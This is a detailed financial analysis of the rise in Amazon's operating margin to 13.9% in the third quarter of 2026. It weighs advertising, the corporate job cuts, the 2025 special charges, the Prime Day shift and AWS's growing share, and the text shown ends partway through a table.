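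Small reductions in unit costs save Amazon a lot of money. Its fulfillment expense was $27.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so a 1% reduction would save almost $0.3 billion a quarter, not counting any savings on shipping. At 2026 sales, that would raise the retail margin by nearly 0.2 percentage points. Several years of such reductions could explain much of the long-run improvement in retail margins, but one year's reduction could explain only a little of the rise from 4.1% to 6.6%.

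### Advertising growth

Advertising has much lower sales than the stores but is probably far more profitable. Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* that advertising brought in $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 10.9% from a year earlier, or 12% excluding currency effects. Over twelve months the total was $78.0 billion.

Amazon sells these advertisements to merchants, manufacturers, publishers and authors. Many are sponsored listings, which appear among the store's search results. Others are display advertisements on Amazon's and other companies' sites, and commercials on Prime Video. Amazon does not say how much each type brings in.

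Advertising growth slowed abruptly in the third quarter. Excluding currency effects, advertising sales had grown 22% in each of the four quarters to March 2026 and 26% in the second quarter. Amazon blamed the timing of Prime Day and a few other events. Management said timing had taken about 8.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, 华尔街见闻 reported. That amounts to $1.5 billion of sales. Without the timing effect, growth would have been around 20%.

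Combining the second and third quarters removes most of the Prime Day effect, since the event fell within those two quarters in both 2025 and 2026. Their combined advertising sales rose 18%, from $33.4 billion to $39.4 billion, or nearly 19% excluding currency effects, so advertising growth slowed somewhat even after allowing for Prime Day. If all of the $1.5 billion had moved into the second quarter, growth in that quarter would have been about 17% without it. The other timing factors may have moved some spending outside the two quarters, which complicates this estimate.

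Amazon's forecast also points to slower advertising growth. Rijo reported that the company told investors to expect growth in the high teens in the fourth quarter, compared with 22% a year earlier. That would still be faster than retail sales have been growing, so advertising would keep rising as a share of the retail segments' revenue.

### How much advertising might earn

Showing a shopper a sponsored listing costs Amazon very little, because the shopper has already come to the store and a merchant provides the product and the text. Amazon pays for software, computing and sales staff, but another click on an advertisement adds almost nothing to those costs. Commercials on Prime Video may be less profitable, depending on how much of the cost of films and sports rights one counts against them.

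Amazon does not publish its advertising margin, so the table below uses illustrative margins of 30%, 40% and 50%. It shows how much of the retail segments' $10.3 billion would be left for everything else in each case.

| Assumed advertising margin | Advertising profit ($bn) | Profit left for everything else ($bn) | Margin on the other $136.4bn of retail sales | Advertising profit added since Q3 2025 ($bn) |
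|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.0 |

If advertising's margin was above about 52%, it earned more than the whole $10.3 billion, and the rest of the retail segments lost money. "Everything else" includes new ventures as well as the stores, so the stores probably earned more than the table's figure for that category.

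Advertising could therefore account for most of retail profit but little of its growth. If the advertising margin stayed the same over the year, which is the assumption used in the last column, advertising contributed between $0.6 billion and $1.0 billion of the reported $4.3 billion increase. Even if the extra $1.9 billion of advertising sales had cost Amazon nothing, advertising would have contributed only 45% of the increase.

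Excluding the settlement reduces the increase in retail operating income to $1.8 billion, which makes advertising's share look larger. At a 40% margin, advertising would account for $0.8 billion of the increase and everything else for $1.0 billion. If the retail segments also bore more than $1.0 billion of the 2025 severance, then excluding the special charges, everything apart from advertising earned less than a year earlier.

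Advertising also raised the retail margin by growing from 12.0% to 12.6% of retail sales over the year. If advertising had a 40% margin and everything else earned about 2%, this shift added roughly 0.2 percentage points. The effect would have been greater in a normal year. Management says Amazon lost $1.5 billion of advertising sales to timing, which at margins of 30% to 50% would have added $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion of profit.

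### Whether advertising profit belongs to the stores

The calculation above treats advertising as a separate business, but most of it could not exist without the stores. A headphone maker pays for a sponsored listing because millions of people search for headphones on Amazon. They search there because of the selection, prices and quick delivery, which the stores pay for. If Amazon raised prices or slowed delivery to improve the stores' profit, it could lose shoppers and then advertisers.

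Accountants face the same difficulty whenever one activity produces two kinds of revenue. A newspaper's reporting attracts both subscribers and advertisers, and accountants cannot calculate how much of the reporters' pay belongs to each. Amazon could charge the full cost of free delivery to the stores, which would make advertising look extremely profitable. Or it could charge part of that cost to advertising, as the price of attracting an audience, which would make the stores look better without changing total profit.

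Some advertising revenue may also take the place of other income. A merchant who has to spend $3 on advertising to sell a $50 lamp may regard the $3 as another selling fee on top of Amazon's commission. If Amazon had charged a higher commission and sold fewer advertisements, merchants would pay about the same, but the accounts would show more profit in seller services and less in advertising.

Advertising's contribution is easier to separate from the stores' when measuring growth. Advertising sales rose $1.9 billion over the year, which limits how much extra profit they could have supplied directly, however Amazon divides its shared costs. The limit does not cover indirect effects. For example, Amazon might have used advertising income to pay for lower prices, gaining sales recorded under online stores or seller services.

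Advertising's apparent profit leaves out what Amazon spends to keep shoppers in its stores, so it is safer to treat the stores and advertising as one business when explaining the company's overall margin.

### Satellites and faster delivery

The retail segments' costs also include projects that have little to do with current shopping. The most expensive one with a published figure is Amazon Leo, a satellite network Amazon is building to sell internet access. MarketBeat reported that Amazon's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 included $1 billion of costs related to Leo.

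If Leo cost the same amount in the third quarter, retail operating income without it would have been $11.3 billion, and the retail margin would have been 7.2% instead of 6.6%. Amazon's overall margin would have been about half a percentage point higher. Leo's total cash cost is larger, because Amazon's planned $220 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 also includes satellites, as D'Innocenzio reported.

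Amazon is also spending to deliver faster in places where delivery is expensive. In October 2025, Jassy announced an investment of more than $4 billion in rural delivery and faster fulfillment across the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon invests $1.9B in delivery partner network as Q3 profits rise*. By then, Amazon had increased the number of rural communities with same-day or next-day delivery by 60%, about half of the expansion it planned.

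Fast delivery costs more in rural areas than in cities. Houses are farther apart, so a driver makes fewer stops in a day, and a small warehouse near a country town has fewer customers over whom to spread its rent and staff costs. The cost per parcel can fall if faster delivery leads people to order more, but Amazon has to pay for the buildings and routes before it knows how much more they will order.

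By the first quarter of 2026, Amazon had delivered more than a billion items the same day or overnight, according to its results for that quarter. The results do not show how the cost of these deliveries compares with that of slower ones. Where stock is already close to the customer, a same-day delivery may cost no more than one that takes two days. But if a van has to leave half-full to meet a deadline, each parcel costs more to deliver.

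In the earnings release, Jassy mentioned newer businesses including Pharmacy and Zoox, Amazon's self-driving taxi company. Amazon does not publish their operating income. If they lose money, they lower the retail margin as Leo does, and the established stores are more profitable than the segment results suggest.

### Jassy's double-digit margin

In a Chinese translation of the October call published by 华尔街见闻, Jassy said he knew of no other retailer near Amazon's size growing so quickly with a double-digit operating margin, with advertising included. The reported margin of Amazon's retail segments, which also includes advertising, was 6.6% in the third quarter and about 6.8% over twelve months. A 10% margin in the third quarter would have required $15.6 billion of operating income, $5.3 billion more than the segments earned.

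Jassy may have been leaving out Leo and other new businesses, which would make sense in a description of the stores. But Leo, at $1 billion a quarter, would account for less than a fifth of the gap. The other new businesses would have to be losing more than $4 billion a quarter combined, unless he also excludes other costs.

The claim is easier to reconcile with the results for North America alone. A 10% margin there would have required $11.3 billion of operating income in the third quarter, but Amazon reported $8.7 billion. The $2.6 billion gap is half as large, and Leo could account for about two fifths of it.

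He may also have been thinking of a stronger quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, North America earned $11.5 billion on $127.1 billion of sales, a 9.0% margin. Adding back all of that quarter's severance and write-downs would raise the margin to about 10.1%, though some of the severance probably belonged to other segments. But holiday quarters are unusually busy for a retailer, and North America's margin for all of 2025 was 6.9%.

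Amazon hasn't defined the double-digit figure, so it is best understood as Jassy's view of the established stores and their advertising. It can't replace the reported 6.6% in explaining the company's 13.9% margin, because the 13.9% includes the costs of Leo, International and everything else in the retail segments.

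## The argument that cost-cutting raised the margin

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Amazon announced that it would cut about 30,000 corporate jobs, 14,000 on October 28, 2025, and 16,000 more on January 28, 2026. GeekWire called these the largest job cuts in the company's history. Corporate employees include engineers, managers and office staff, but not the people who pack orders in warehouses.

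Nearly all of these employees were still on the payroll in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon gave most of those in the United States 90 days to look for another job inside the company, and for the second round that period ended in late April 2026. The third quarter of 2026 should therefore include close to the full saving.

Dabo (2026) reported that the January cuts affected cloud computing, retail, human resources and media. In the two years before October 2025, Amazon had gradually made smaller staff cuts in books, devices and its podcast business, Wondery, according to DW. The savings from those earlier cuts were already lowering costs in the third quarter of 2025, so they explain little of the increase since then.

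### Why Amazon cut the jobs

Amazon's explanation changed within days. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, announced the first round of cuts in a letter that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet, CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’* reported. Two days later, when an analyst asked about the cuts on the earnings call, Jassy said they were mainly meant to create a flatter organization that makes decisions faster, and were not purely about money or AI, according to the summary in Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

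In her January memo (Amazon, 2026), Galetti gave a similar reason: "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy." She said the second round came from teams that had not finished reorganizing in October. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) placed Amazon among several companies that had recently targeted managers.

AI may still have influenced the decision. In June 2025, Jassy said that generative AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce in the coming years, according to DW.

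Amazon saves the same amount on a job that stays empty whatever its reason for cutting it, but the reason affects how much of the savings it spends elsewhere. A company that removes a layer of managers to speed up decisions, for example, may use their salaries to hire engineers. Galetti said Amazon would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic. She also said it did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months, although individual teams would continue to make adjustments.

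### What the cuts might save

The saving depends on how much each job cost. The table uses three assumed averages, which include salary, share awards, benefits, payroll taxes and office expenses. The true average is uncertain because the cuts were worldwide and covered jobs with very different pay.

| Assumed yearly cost per job | Saving per year ($bn) | Saving per quarter ($bn) | Percentage points of margin, Q3 2026 | Share of the 4.2-point increase |
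|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 13% |
| $200,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 18% |
| $300,000 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 26% |

If each job cost Amazon an average of $200,000 a year, the cuts saved $1.5 billion in the quarter, which accounts for less than a fifth of the rise in the margin. The cuts would account for the whole rise only if the average job had cost $1.1 million a year.

The job cuts matter more when the special charges of 2025 are excluded. Without those charges, the margin rose only about 1.8 points, from 12.1% to 13.9%. A saving of $1.5 billion would account for 40% of that increase, or 60% if each job cut saved $300,000. Job cuts could therefore be one of the larger causes of the underlying improvement, if Amazon kept most of the saving.

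The savings would pay for very little of Amazon's investment in AI. Saving $6 billion a year would cover less than 3% of the $220 billion in capital expenditure Amazon plans for 2026, or about ten days of that spending.

### What the estimate leaves out

New hiring is probably the largest omission. If Amazon cut 30,000 jobs at $200,000 each and then created 10,000 new ones at $300,000, perhaps for AI specialists, the new jobs would cancel half the saving. Some people who lost their jobs will also have found others at Amazon. This doesn't reduce the saving when they fill vacancies that Amazon would otherwise have filled from outside.

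Pay rises for the remaining staff also hide some of the saving in the accounts. For every 100,000 employees who cost an average of $200,000 a year, a 4% raise adds $0.2 billion to quarterly costs and lowers the margin by 0.1 points. Amazon would probably have given most of those raises without the job cuts, so they do not make the cuts less effective.

The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only existing jobs. A fast-growing company normally adds office staff as its sales rise. Suppose corporate pay was 8% of Amazon's sales in the third quarter of 2025 and the company then held it at the same dollar amount. With sales up 12%, corporate pay would have fallen to 7.1% of sales a year later, adding about 0.9 percentage points to the margin. Slower hiring can save as much as a large round of layoffs, with no severance and much less publicity.

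Removing managers may have indirect effects too. A team that needs fewer approvals might launch a product or abandon a bad project sooner, but losing experienced people might lead to expensive mistakes. Neither effect is likely to be visible within a few quarters.

### Stock-based pay

Part of what Amazon saves by cutting a job is stock pay. Amazon pays many corporate employees partly in restricted stock units, which become shares if the employee stays long enough. Under accounting rules, Amazon records these awards as an operating cost, spread over the years in which the employee earns them. If an employee earns $80,000 of shares in a year, operating income falls by $80,000, just as it would with a salary of that size, even though Amazon pays no cash for the shares.

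When an employee leaves before a stock award vests and forfeits it, Amazon stops recording the expense. It can also reverse the expense already recorded for shares the employee will never receive. The reversal raises profit once, while the saving on future expense lasts as long as the job stays empty. Most reversals from the January cuts probably came in the first half of 2026, so they should have added little to the third-quarter margin.

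The ordinary expense lines already include stock-based pay. An engineer's awards count as technology costs and a marketer's as marketing costs, so adding stock-based pay to those lines would count it twice. At the third quarter's level of sales, each $1 billion reduction in stock-based pay adds 0.5 percentage points to the margin if nothing else changes. But a company can reduce stock-based pay without lowering its total staff costs by paying people more in cash and less in shares. A fall between the second and third quarters is also weak evidence of job cuts because of the annual pay cycle.

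### Which costs fell as a share of sales

Amazon's total operating costs fell from 90.3% of sales in the third quarter of 2025 to 86.1% a year later, calculated from the exact sales and operating income in 凤凰网's *亚马逊2026年Q3财报* (2026). The table divides the 2025 costs into the lines that Amazon reports. Its last column shows what each line would have been in 2026 if it had stayed at its 2025 share of sales.

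| Expense line | Q3 2025 ($bn) | Share of sales, Q3 2025 | Amount for the same share in Q3 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of sales | 88.7 | 49.2% | 99.4 |
| Fulfillment | 27.7 | 15.4% | 31.0 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 29.0 | 16.1% | 32.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 11.7 | 6.5% | 13.1 |
| Administration and other | 5.8 | 3.2% | 6.5 |
| Total | 162.7 | 90.3% | 182.4 |

Actual costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $173.9 billion, $8.5 billion below the total in the last column. Much of that difference did not come from cutting costs. AWS buys hardly any merchandise and delivers no parcels, so when it grows faster than the stores, cost of sales and fulfillment fall as a share of Amazon's total sales.

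The segment results allow a rough estimate of this effect. The retail segments' costs, excluding the settlement, rose 5% over the year. If cost of sales and fulfillment rose at the same rate, cost of sales fell from 49.2% to about 46% of Amazon's sales, and fulfillment fell from 15.4% to about 14.4%. These declines would account for nearly all of the 4.2-point increase in the margin. But corporate job cuts have little direct effect on either cost, because the two consist mostly of merchandise, shipping and warehouse work.

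The same shift toward services appeared earlier in 2026. In the three months to March, product sales rose 11% to $71.3 billion, while service sales rose 20% to $110.2 billion (Amazon, 2026). Products' share of total sales fell from 41% to 39% in a year.

The last line of the table probably fell for a different reason. Its 2025 figure almost certainly includes the $2.5 billion settlement, which does not belong under merchandise, delivery, technology or marketing. Without the settlement, that figure would have been about 1.8% of sales instead of 3.2%. Administration costs could therefore look much lower in 2026 even if Amazon had cut no administrative jobs.

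Savings on corporate staff should appear mainly in technology, marketing and ordinary administration. Assuming again that cost of sales and fulfillment grew 5%, these other costs rose from about 24.3% of sales to 25.6%. Their share would have fallen only if cost of sales and fulfillment had grown by more than 7%. That seems unlikely, because sales of Amazon's own goods grew only 2% and the retail segments' total sales grew 6%. So these other costs probably rose as a share of sales despite the job cuts.

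### Why the technology line hides the saving

The technology and infrastructure expense combines the pay of many engineers with the cost of data centers and other equipment, which has been growing quickly. In its note on segments, Amazon says that it allocates most infrastructure costs to AWS based on usage, and that most technology costs are incurred in the United States and included in the North America and AWS segments.

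AWS's total costs rose $6.6 billion between the two third quarters, from 12.0% of Amazon's sales to 14.0%. If half of a $1.5 billion saving came from engineers and other technical staff, it would have lowered the technology line by about $0.75 billion. An increase in infrastructure spending several times that size would more than offset the saving, so the technology line could rise even if Amazon did save on salaries.

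Severance also raised the 2025 figure. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing Amazon's filing for that quarter, attributes the increase in technology and infrastructure costs mainly to infrastructure, including depreciation, and to severance. The total could therefore have fallen afterwards without any reduction in normal pay.

If Amazon published separate figures for corporate pay and headcount, readers could work out how much of the change in payroll came from fewer employees, higher pay and a different mix of jobs. They cannot do this from the expense lines, because each one combines pay with other costs.

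### Whether the record depended on the job cuts

The timing of the cuts allows another test. Suppose each job cost $200,000 a year and Amazon stopped paying for it 90 days after the announcement. The first round would then have started lowering costs in late January, and the second in late April. The table shows what the margin would have been without those savings.

| Quarter | Estimated saving ($bn) | Reported margin | Margin without the saving |
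|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 0.5 | 13.1% | 12.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.3 | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.5 | 13.9% | 13.2% |

The third quarter would still have had the highest margin, but only narrowly. At $300,000 per job, the second and third quarters would have been about level, at 12.8%. The cuts probably helped raise margins in all three quarters of 2026 above those of 2025, but they contributed much less to the rise from the second quarter to the third, because most of the savings had started by the second quarter.

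## The argument that an easy comparison and the calendar helped

Amazon charged most of the severance pay for those job cuts to the third quarter of 2025, which makes the rise in the margin since then look larger. Without that severance and the legal settlement in the same quarter, the 2025 margin would have been 12.1% instead of 9.7%, and operating income would have grown 29% over the following year instead of 61%.

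The charges affect the size of the increase but not the 13.9% margin, which is Amazon's highest. But Amazon also moved Prime Day out of the third quarter in most large countries in 2026, and that may have changed the margin itself.

### The settlement and the severance

The settlement ended a lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of signing people up for Prime without their consent. Without the $2.5 billion charge, Amazon says, its North America segment would have earned $7.3 billion instead of $4.8 billion.

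The other $1.8 billion was an estimate of severance costs. Amazon announced the first job cuts four weeks after the quarter ended, but a company has to record severance as soon as the payments are probable and it can estimate them, so Amazon recorded the cost before any of the savings.

Amazon said only that all three segments bore some of the severance. According to VectorShift's summary of the October 2025 call, International's margin would have risen over the year without severance. It fell from 3.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 2.9% a year later, so International must have borne at least $0.28 billion, leaving at most about $1.5 billion for North America and AWS together.

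The table shows how large each segment's severance charge would have had to be in 2025 to account for its entire margin gain over the following year.

| Segment | Margin without the settlement, Q3 2025 | Margin, Q3 2026 | Severance that would cancel the gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 6.9% | 7.7% | 0.9 |
| International | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.3 |
| AWS | 34.6% | 38.6% | 1.3 |

International bore at least about $0.3 billion of severance, which accounts for most of its improvement. At least one of North America and AWS must have improved, because canceling both gains would take $2.2 billion of severance and together they bore no more than $1.5 billion. AWS's gain would disappear only if North America had borne $0.2 billion or less, which is hard to believe for a segment with so many corporate staff.

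For the whole company, the special charges account for 2.4 points of the 4.2-point increase in the margin, or 56%, and about 40% of the $10.7 billion increase in operating income. The shares differ because operating income had to grow by $2.1 billion just to keep the margin unchanged as sales grew.

A comparison with the third quarter of 2024 also avoids the unusual quarter. Operating income was $17.41 billion then and $17.42 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so it rose 61% over two years as well as over one, which is about 27% a year over the longer period. The margin in the 2024 quarter was 11.0%, about three points below the record.

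### Whether to leave the charges out

Excluding the settlement is reasonable for judging how the stores and AWS performed, because a fine for past conduct has little to do with the cost of running them in a given quarter. But Amazon had three more large charges in the fourth quarter of 2025, and such charges totaled $6.7 billion, or 1.7% of sales, in the second half of that year. A company this large will probably have more lawsuits, tax disputes and reorganizations. A quarter without large charges, as the third quarter of 2026 appears to have been, is therefore somewhat better than normal.

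The adjusted base excludes severance for the job cuts, but the 2026 margin includes the savings from them. If Amazon had spread the $2.5 billion of severance from both rounds of cuts evenly over four quarters, including the third quarter of 2026, the record margin would have been about 13.6%. Accounting rules do not allow this, but it would show more fairly what the savings cost.

The next comparison will also be easy, because special charges reduced operating income in the fourth quarter of 2025. Xinhua reported that Amazon expects operating income of $28.5 billion to $33.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would be 14% to 34% more than the $25.0 billion it earned a year earlier. Without the special charges, Amazon would have earned $27.4 billion in that quarter, and the expected growth would be 4% to 22%.

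### The move of Prime Day

Amazon estimated that without the move to the second quarter, third-quarter sales would have grown about four percentage points faster, or roughly 16% instead of 12%.

Four percent of the previous year's sales is $7.2 billion. The estimate could also refer to growth with Prime Day removed from both years, which is how Amazon described a similar figure in July. On that definition, the event was worth about $6.2 billion in 2025. The calculations below use $7.2 billion.

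Nearly all of those sales belong to the retail segments, which would have grown about 11% instead of 6% without the shift. 华尔街见闻 said that growth without the shift was 6% in North America and 8% in International, but Amazon reported those rates with the shift included. The site also noted that online store sales grew at their slowest pace since early 2023. Most of that slowdown came from the calendar, and online store sales rose about 8% in the second and third quarters combined.

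Moving the $7.2 billion in sales out of the third quarter raised that quarter's operating margin if those sales would have earned less than 13.9%, or $1.0 billion, in operating income.

| Margin on the moved sales | Operating income on them ($bn) | Q3 2026 margin if they had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 5% | 0.4 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 13.8% |
| 13.9% | 1.0 | 13.9% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 14.1% |

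It is not obvious which row is right. The retail segments earn less than 7% on average, and Prime Day is a discount event, which suggests a low margin. But the margin on the extra orders could be higher than average, because they add mainly the cost of goods, packing and delivery, while Amazon pays for warehouses, software and managers with or without a sale. Suppliers and merchants may also pay for part of the discounts.

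Advertising makes a high margin more plausible. Changes in timing, including Prime Day's, took about $1.5 billion of advertising sales out of Amazon's third quarter. If showing those advertisements would have cost almost nothing, they could have supplied the whole $1.0 billion even with no profit on the goods. But if Amazon sold many goods below cost to attract shoppers, the advertising profit may only have covered those losses.

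Some shoppers also put off purchases until Prime Day and then buy less in the following weeks. Because Prime Day was in the second quarter, part of that slower period may have fallen in the third quarter, which could have lost ordinary sales as well as sales from the event.

### One-off gains in the second quarter of 2026

Unusual gains in the second quarter make it harder to isolate the profit from Prime Day in that quarter's results. Olsavsky told analysts in July that tariff refunds and a change in the value of energy contracts had together reduced Amazon's expenses by about $1.2 billion, according to StatementDog. Each accounted for half.

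Amazon signs long-term contracts for electricity to supply its current and future operations. Accounting rules treat some of these contracts as derivatives because of their terms. Amazon must revalue those contracts at the end of every quarter and record the change in value in its operating expenses, even if it has not yet bought any electricity under them.

Suppose a contract entitles Amazon to one gigawatt of power around the clock for ten years, or about 88 million megawatt-hours, at a fixed price. If the expected market price over those years rises by $7 per megawatt-hour, the contract's value rises by roughly $0.6 billion, before discounting to present value. Amazon records the gain at once, although it receives no cash. If expected prices fall again, it records a loss.

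Most of the gain went to AWS, raising its second-quarter margin by 1.3 points. The gain raised the whole company's margin by only 0.3 points, because AWS brings in about a fifth of sales. It was unrelated to how many customers AWS served or how well it ran its servers. Olsavsky said these revaluations had not been significant in earlier quarters, so the 2025 figures need no similar correction.

The tariff refunds, also about $0.6 billion, were counted in the North America segment. They were small for a retailer of Amazon's size because suppliers import most of what it sells and pay the tariffs themselves, and because Amazon had bought stock early to avoid the tariffs. Unlike the energy gain, the refunds brought in cash, but they returned costs that Amazon had paid earlier, some of which may have lowered its margins in 2025.

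Without the two one-off items, the second-quarter margin would have been 13.1% instead of 13.7%, and the third quarter would have beaten it by 0.8 points instead of about 0.2. One-off items therefore make the year-on-year increase look larger than it was, but they make the improvement on the second quarter look smaller.

### The second and third quarters combined

Combining the two quarters, as with advertising sales earlier, avoids having to guess what Prime Day earned.

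| Second and third quarters combined | Sales ($bn) | Operating income ($bn) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, reported | 347.9 | 36.6 | 10.5% |
| 2025, without special charges | 347.9 | 40.9 | 11.8% |
| 2026, reported | 402.5 | 55.6 | 13.8% |
| 2026, without the energy gain and tariff refunds | 402.5 | 54.4 | 13.5% |

The reported margin rose 3.3 points. Excluding the special charges of 2025 and the one-off gains of 2026, it rose about 1.7 points, from 11.8% to 13.5%. In the third quarter alone, the increase from the adjusted base was similar, at a little under two points, so the move of Prime Day explains little of the underlying improvement.

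The retail segments did less well on this test. Their combined margin rose from 6.2% in 2025, excluding the settlement, to 6.5% in 2026, excluding the tariff refunds. If they bore more than about $1.1 billion of the 2025 severance costs, their margin fell once those costs are also excluded. Higher fuel and trucking costs partly explain the weaker result. Olsavsky said that a surcharge on merchants, introduced in April, had covered only some of those costs.

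The same two quarters also allow a rough estimate of what the moved sales earned. Retail sales rose by $21.5 billion in the second quarter and $8.8 billion in the third. Moving $7.2 billion of sales back to the third quarter leaves ordinary growth of $14.3 billion and $16.0 billion, respectively. Excluding the settlement and the refunds, retail operating income rose by $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $1.8 billion in the third.

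Let m be the margin on the ordinary growth, q the margin on the moved sales and s the retail segments' share of the 2025 severance, in billions of dollars. If m was the same in both quarters, then:

14.3m + 7.2q = 1.2

16.0m − 7.2q = 1.8 − s

Adding the equations gives 30.3m = 3.0 − s. If the retail segments bore half of the severance ($0.9 billion), m is about 7% and q about 3%. If they bore nearly all of it, q is about 9%. The moved sales earned less than 13.9% in both cases, so moving them raised the third-quarter margin by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

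The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that ordinary growth was equally profitable in both quarters. If fuel or Leo cost more in the second quarter than in the third, the calculation wrongly attributes the extra expense to Prime Day. Prime Day may also have been larger in 2026 than in 2025. Still, the move could have lowered the margin only if q was well above the estimated range.

An effect of 0.2 to 0.4 points is small compared with the increase over the year, but it is as large as the gap between the record margin and the previous quarter's. If Prime Day had stayed in the third quarter, Amazon would have reported a margin of 13.9% to 14.1% for the second quarter and 13.5% to 13.7% for the third, assuming q is between 3% and 9%. It would still have set a record in 2026, but one quarter earlier.

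That earlier record would have depended on the energy gain and the refunds. Without them, and with Prime Day in its old quarter, the second-quarter margin would have been between 13.2% and 13.5%. The third-quarter margin would again have been higher, though perhaps by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Other items in the third quarter of 2026

Amazon's forecast for the third quarter assumed no revaluation of energy contracts and no new restructuring, acquisition or legal settlement. The company earned $1.6 billion more than the top of its forecast range. Part of that excess could have come from an unplanned gain, if there was one.

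Amazon listed no special items in operating income in its summary of third-quarter results. A large new charge is unlikely, since Amazon listed special charges in its summaries for both quarters in the second half of 2025. A gain is harder to rule out, because Amazon left the energy gain and the tariff refunds out of its second-quarter summary, and Olsavsky explained them only on the earnings call.

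Tariff refunds can't have added much, because Olsavsky said in July that Amazon had already received a significant majority of what it expected. He also said that Amazon would pay some of the money to customers whose import charges it could trace, and use the rest to keep prices low. Any such spending in the third quarter would have reduced the retail margin slightly.

Energy contracts are the larger uncertainty. A gain of about $0.5 billion on them, slightly less than in the second quarter, would account for the whole difference between 13.7% and 13.9%. But a fair comparison would exclude unusual gains from both quarters. The third quarter's margin would then still be higher unless that quarter had included about $1.7 billion of such gains, more than the amount by which Amazon beat its forecast. Amazon may also have recorded a loss on the contracts, in which case the underlying margin was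 higher than 13.9%.

A change in how Amazon accounts for Leo's costs could affect the margin. Companies generally record research and development as an operating cost as they spend the money. As Leo moves from development to paid service, which Amazon planned to begin in 2026, more of its costs could qualify as capital expenditure instead.

In its July forecast and its summary of the third quarter, Amazon did not mention moving Leo costs from operating expenses to assets. Moving $0.5 billion of quarterly costs would have raised the margin by about a quarter of a point at first, but depreciation would have reduced it again in later years.

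## How much of the increase each source explains

The figures for three of the explanations add up to 133%, more than the whole increase. AWS supplied 59% of the growth in operating income, the special charges of 2025 account for 56% of the rise in the margin, and job cuts would account for another 18% if each saved $200,000. These figures count some of the same dollars more than once. Severance pay, for example, is part of the special charges, but it also lowered AWS's operating income in 2025 and so makes AWS's growth look larger. Dividing the increase into a mix effect and a rate effect avoids this double counting, because the two add up exactly to the change in the margin.

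### The formula

A company's operating margin is the sum, over its segments, of each segment's share of sales multiplied by its margin. For Amazon in the third quarter of 2026, with North America first, then International and AWS:

(55.9% × 7.7%) + (21.3% × 3.7%) + (22.8% × 38.6%) = 13.9%

Let s be a segment's share of sales and r its margin, with 0 for the third quarter of 2025 and 1 for the third quarter of 2026. The segment's contribution to the company's margin went from s₀r₀ to s₁r₁. Adding and subtracting s₁r₀ gives:

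s₁r₁ − s₀r₀ = (s₁ − s₀)r₀ + s₁(r₁ − r₀)

A segment's mix effect is (s₁ − s₀)r₀, the change in its share multiplied by its old margin. The sum of these effects is how much Amazon's margin would have changed if every segment had kept its 2025 margin. A segment's rate effect is s₁(r₁ − r₀), its new share multiplied by the change in its margin.

AWS's share of sales rose 4.4 points, and the share of the only other group, the retail segments, fell by the same amount. In 2025 AWS earned 30.6 cents more on each dollar of sales than the retail segments did, so this change in mix added about 1.4 points to the operating margin.

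### The breakdown on reported figures

The table uses segment results from Amazon's 2025 and 2026 releases and from Xinhua. Because the 2026 retail results are rounded, the table's figure for either retail segment could be off by about 0.03 points.

| | Share of sales, Q3 2025 | Share of sales, Q3 2026 | Mix effect (points) | Rate effect (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59.0% | 55.9% | −0.14 | 1.79 | 1.65 |
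| International | 22.7% | 21.3% | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| AWS | 18.3% | 22.8% | 1.54 | 0.91 | 2.45 |
| Whole company | 100% | 100% | 1.36 | 2.87 | 4.23 |

In the AWS row, the 4.45-point rise in AWS's share of sales, at its old margin of 34.6%, adds 1.54 percentage points to Amazon's operating margin. The four-point rise in AWS's own margin, applied to 22.8% of sales, adds another 0.91 points.

On these figures, higher segment margins account for 68% of the increase and the shift toward AWS for 32%. The rise in North America's margin is the largest item, but about 1.3 of its 1.79 points come from the legal settlement.

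The last column attributes 58% of the increase to AWS, but that share depends on the method. The table measures each segment's old margin against zero, so a segment that earns exactly the company's average margin and grows faster than the rest contributes more in the table, even though the company's margin stays the same. Analysts can avoid this by measuring each segment's old margin against the company's old margin of 9.7%. AWS's contribution then falls to 2.0 points, North America's rises to almost the same figure, and International's rises to 0.3. North America's rises because it earned less than the average, so the decline in its share of sales pulled the average up.

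AWS accounts for 58% of the increase under one method and 48% under the other, and both methods are defensible. The changes in share add up to zero, so the totals for mix and rate are the same under both methods. This makes them a better guide than the segment totals.

### The breakdown without the special charges

Without the special charges, the 2025 margin was 12.06% and the increase was 1.84 points. Breaking that increase down requires an assumption about how much severance each segment bore. In Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Olsavsky said that most of the severance went into technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and general and administrative expenses. Those expense lines include costs from every segment, so they do not show each segment's share of the severance.

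The table therefore tries three divisions. International bears $0.3 billion in each, close to the minimum that Olsavsky's remarks about its margin imply.

| Severance borne by AWS / North America / International ($bn) | Mix effect (points) | AWS rate effect (points) | North America rate effect (points) | International rate effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1.5 / 0.3 | 1.24 | 0.91 | −0.32 | 0.01 |
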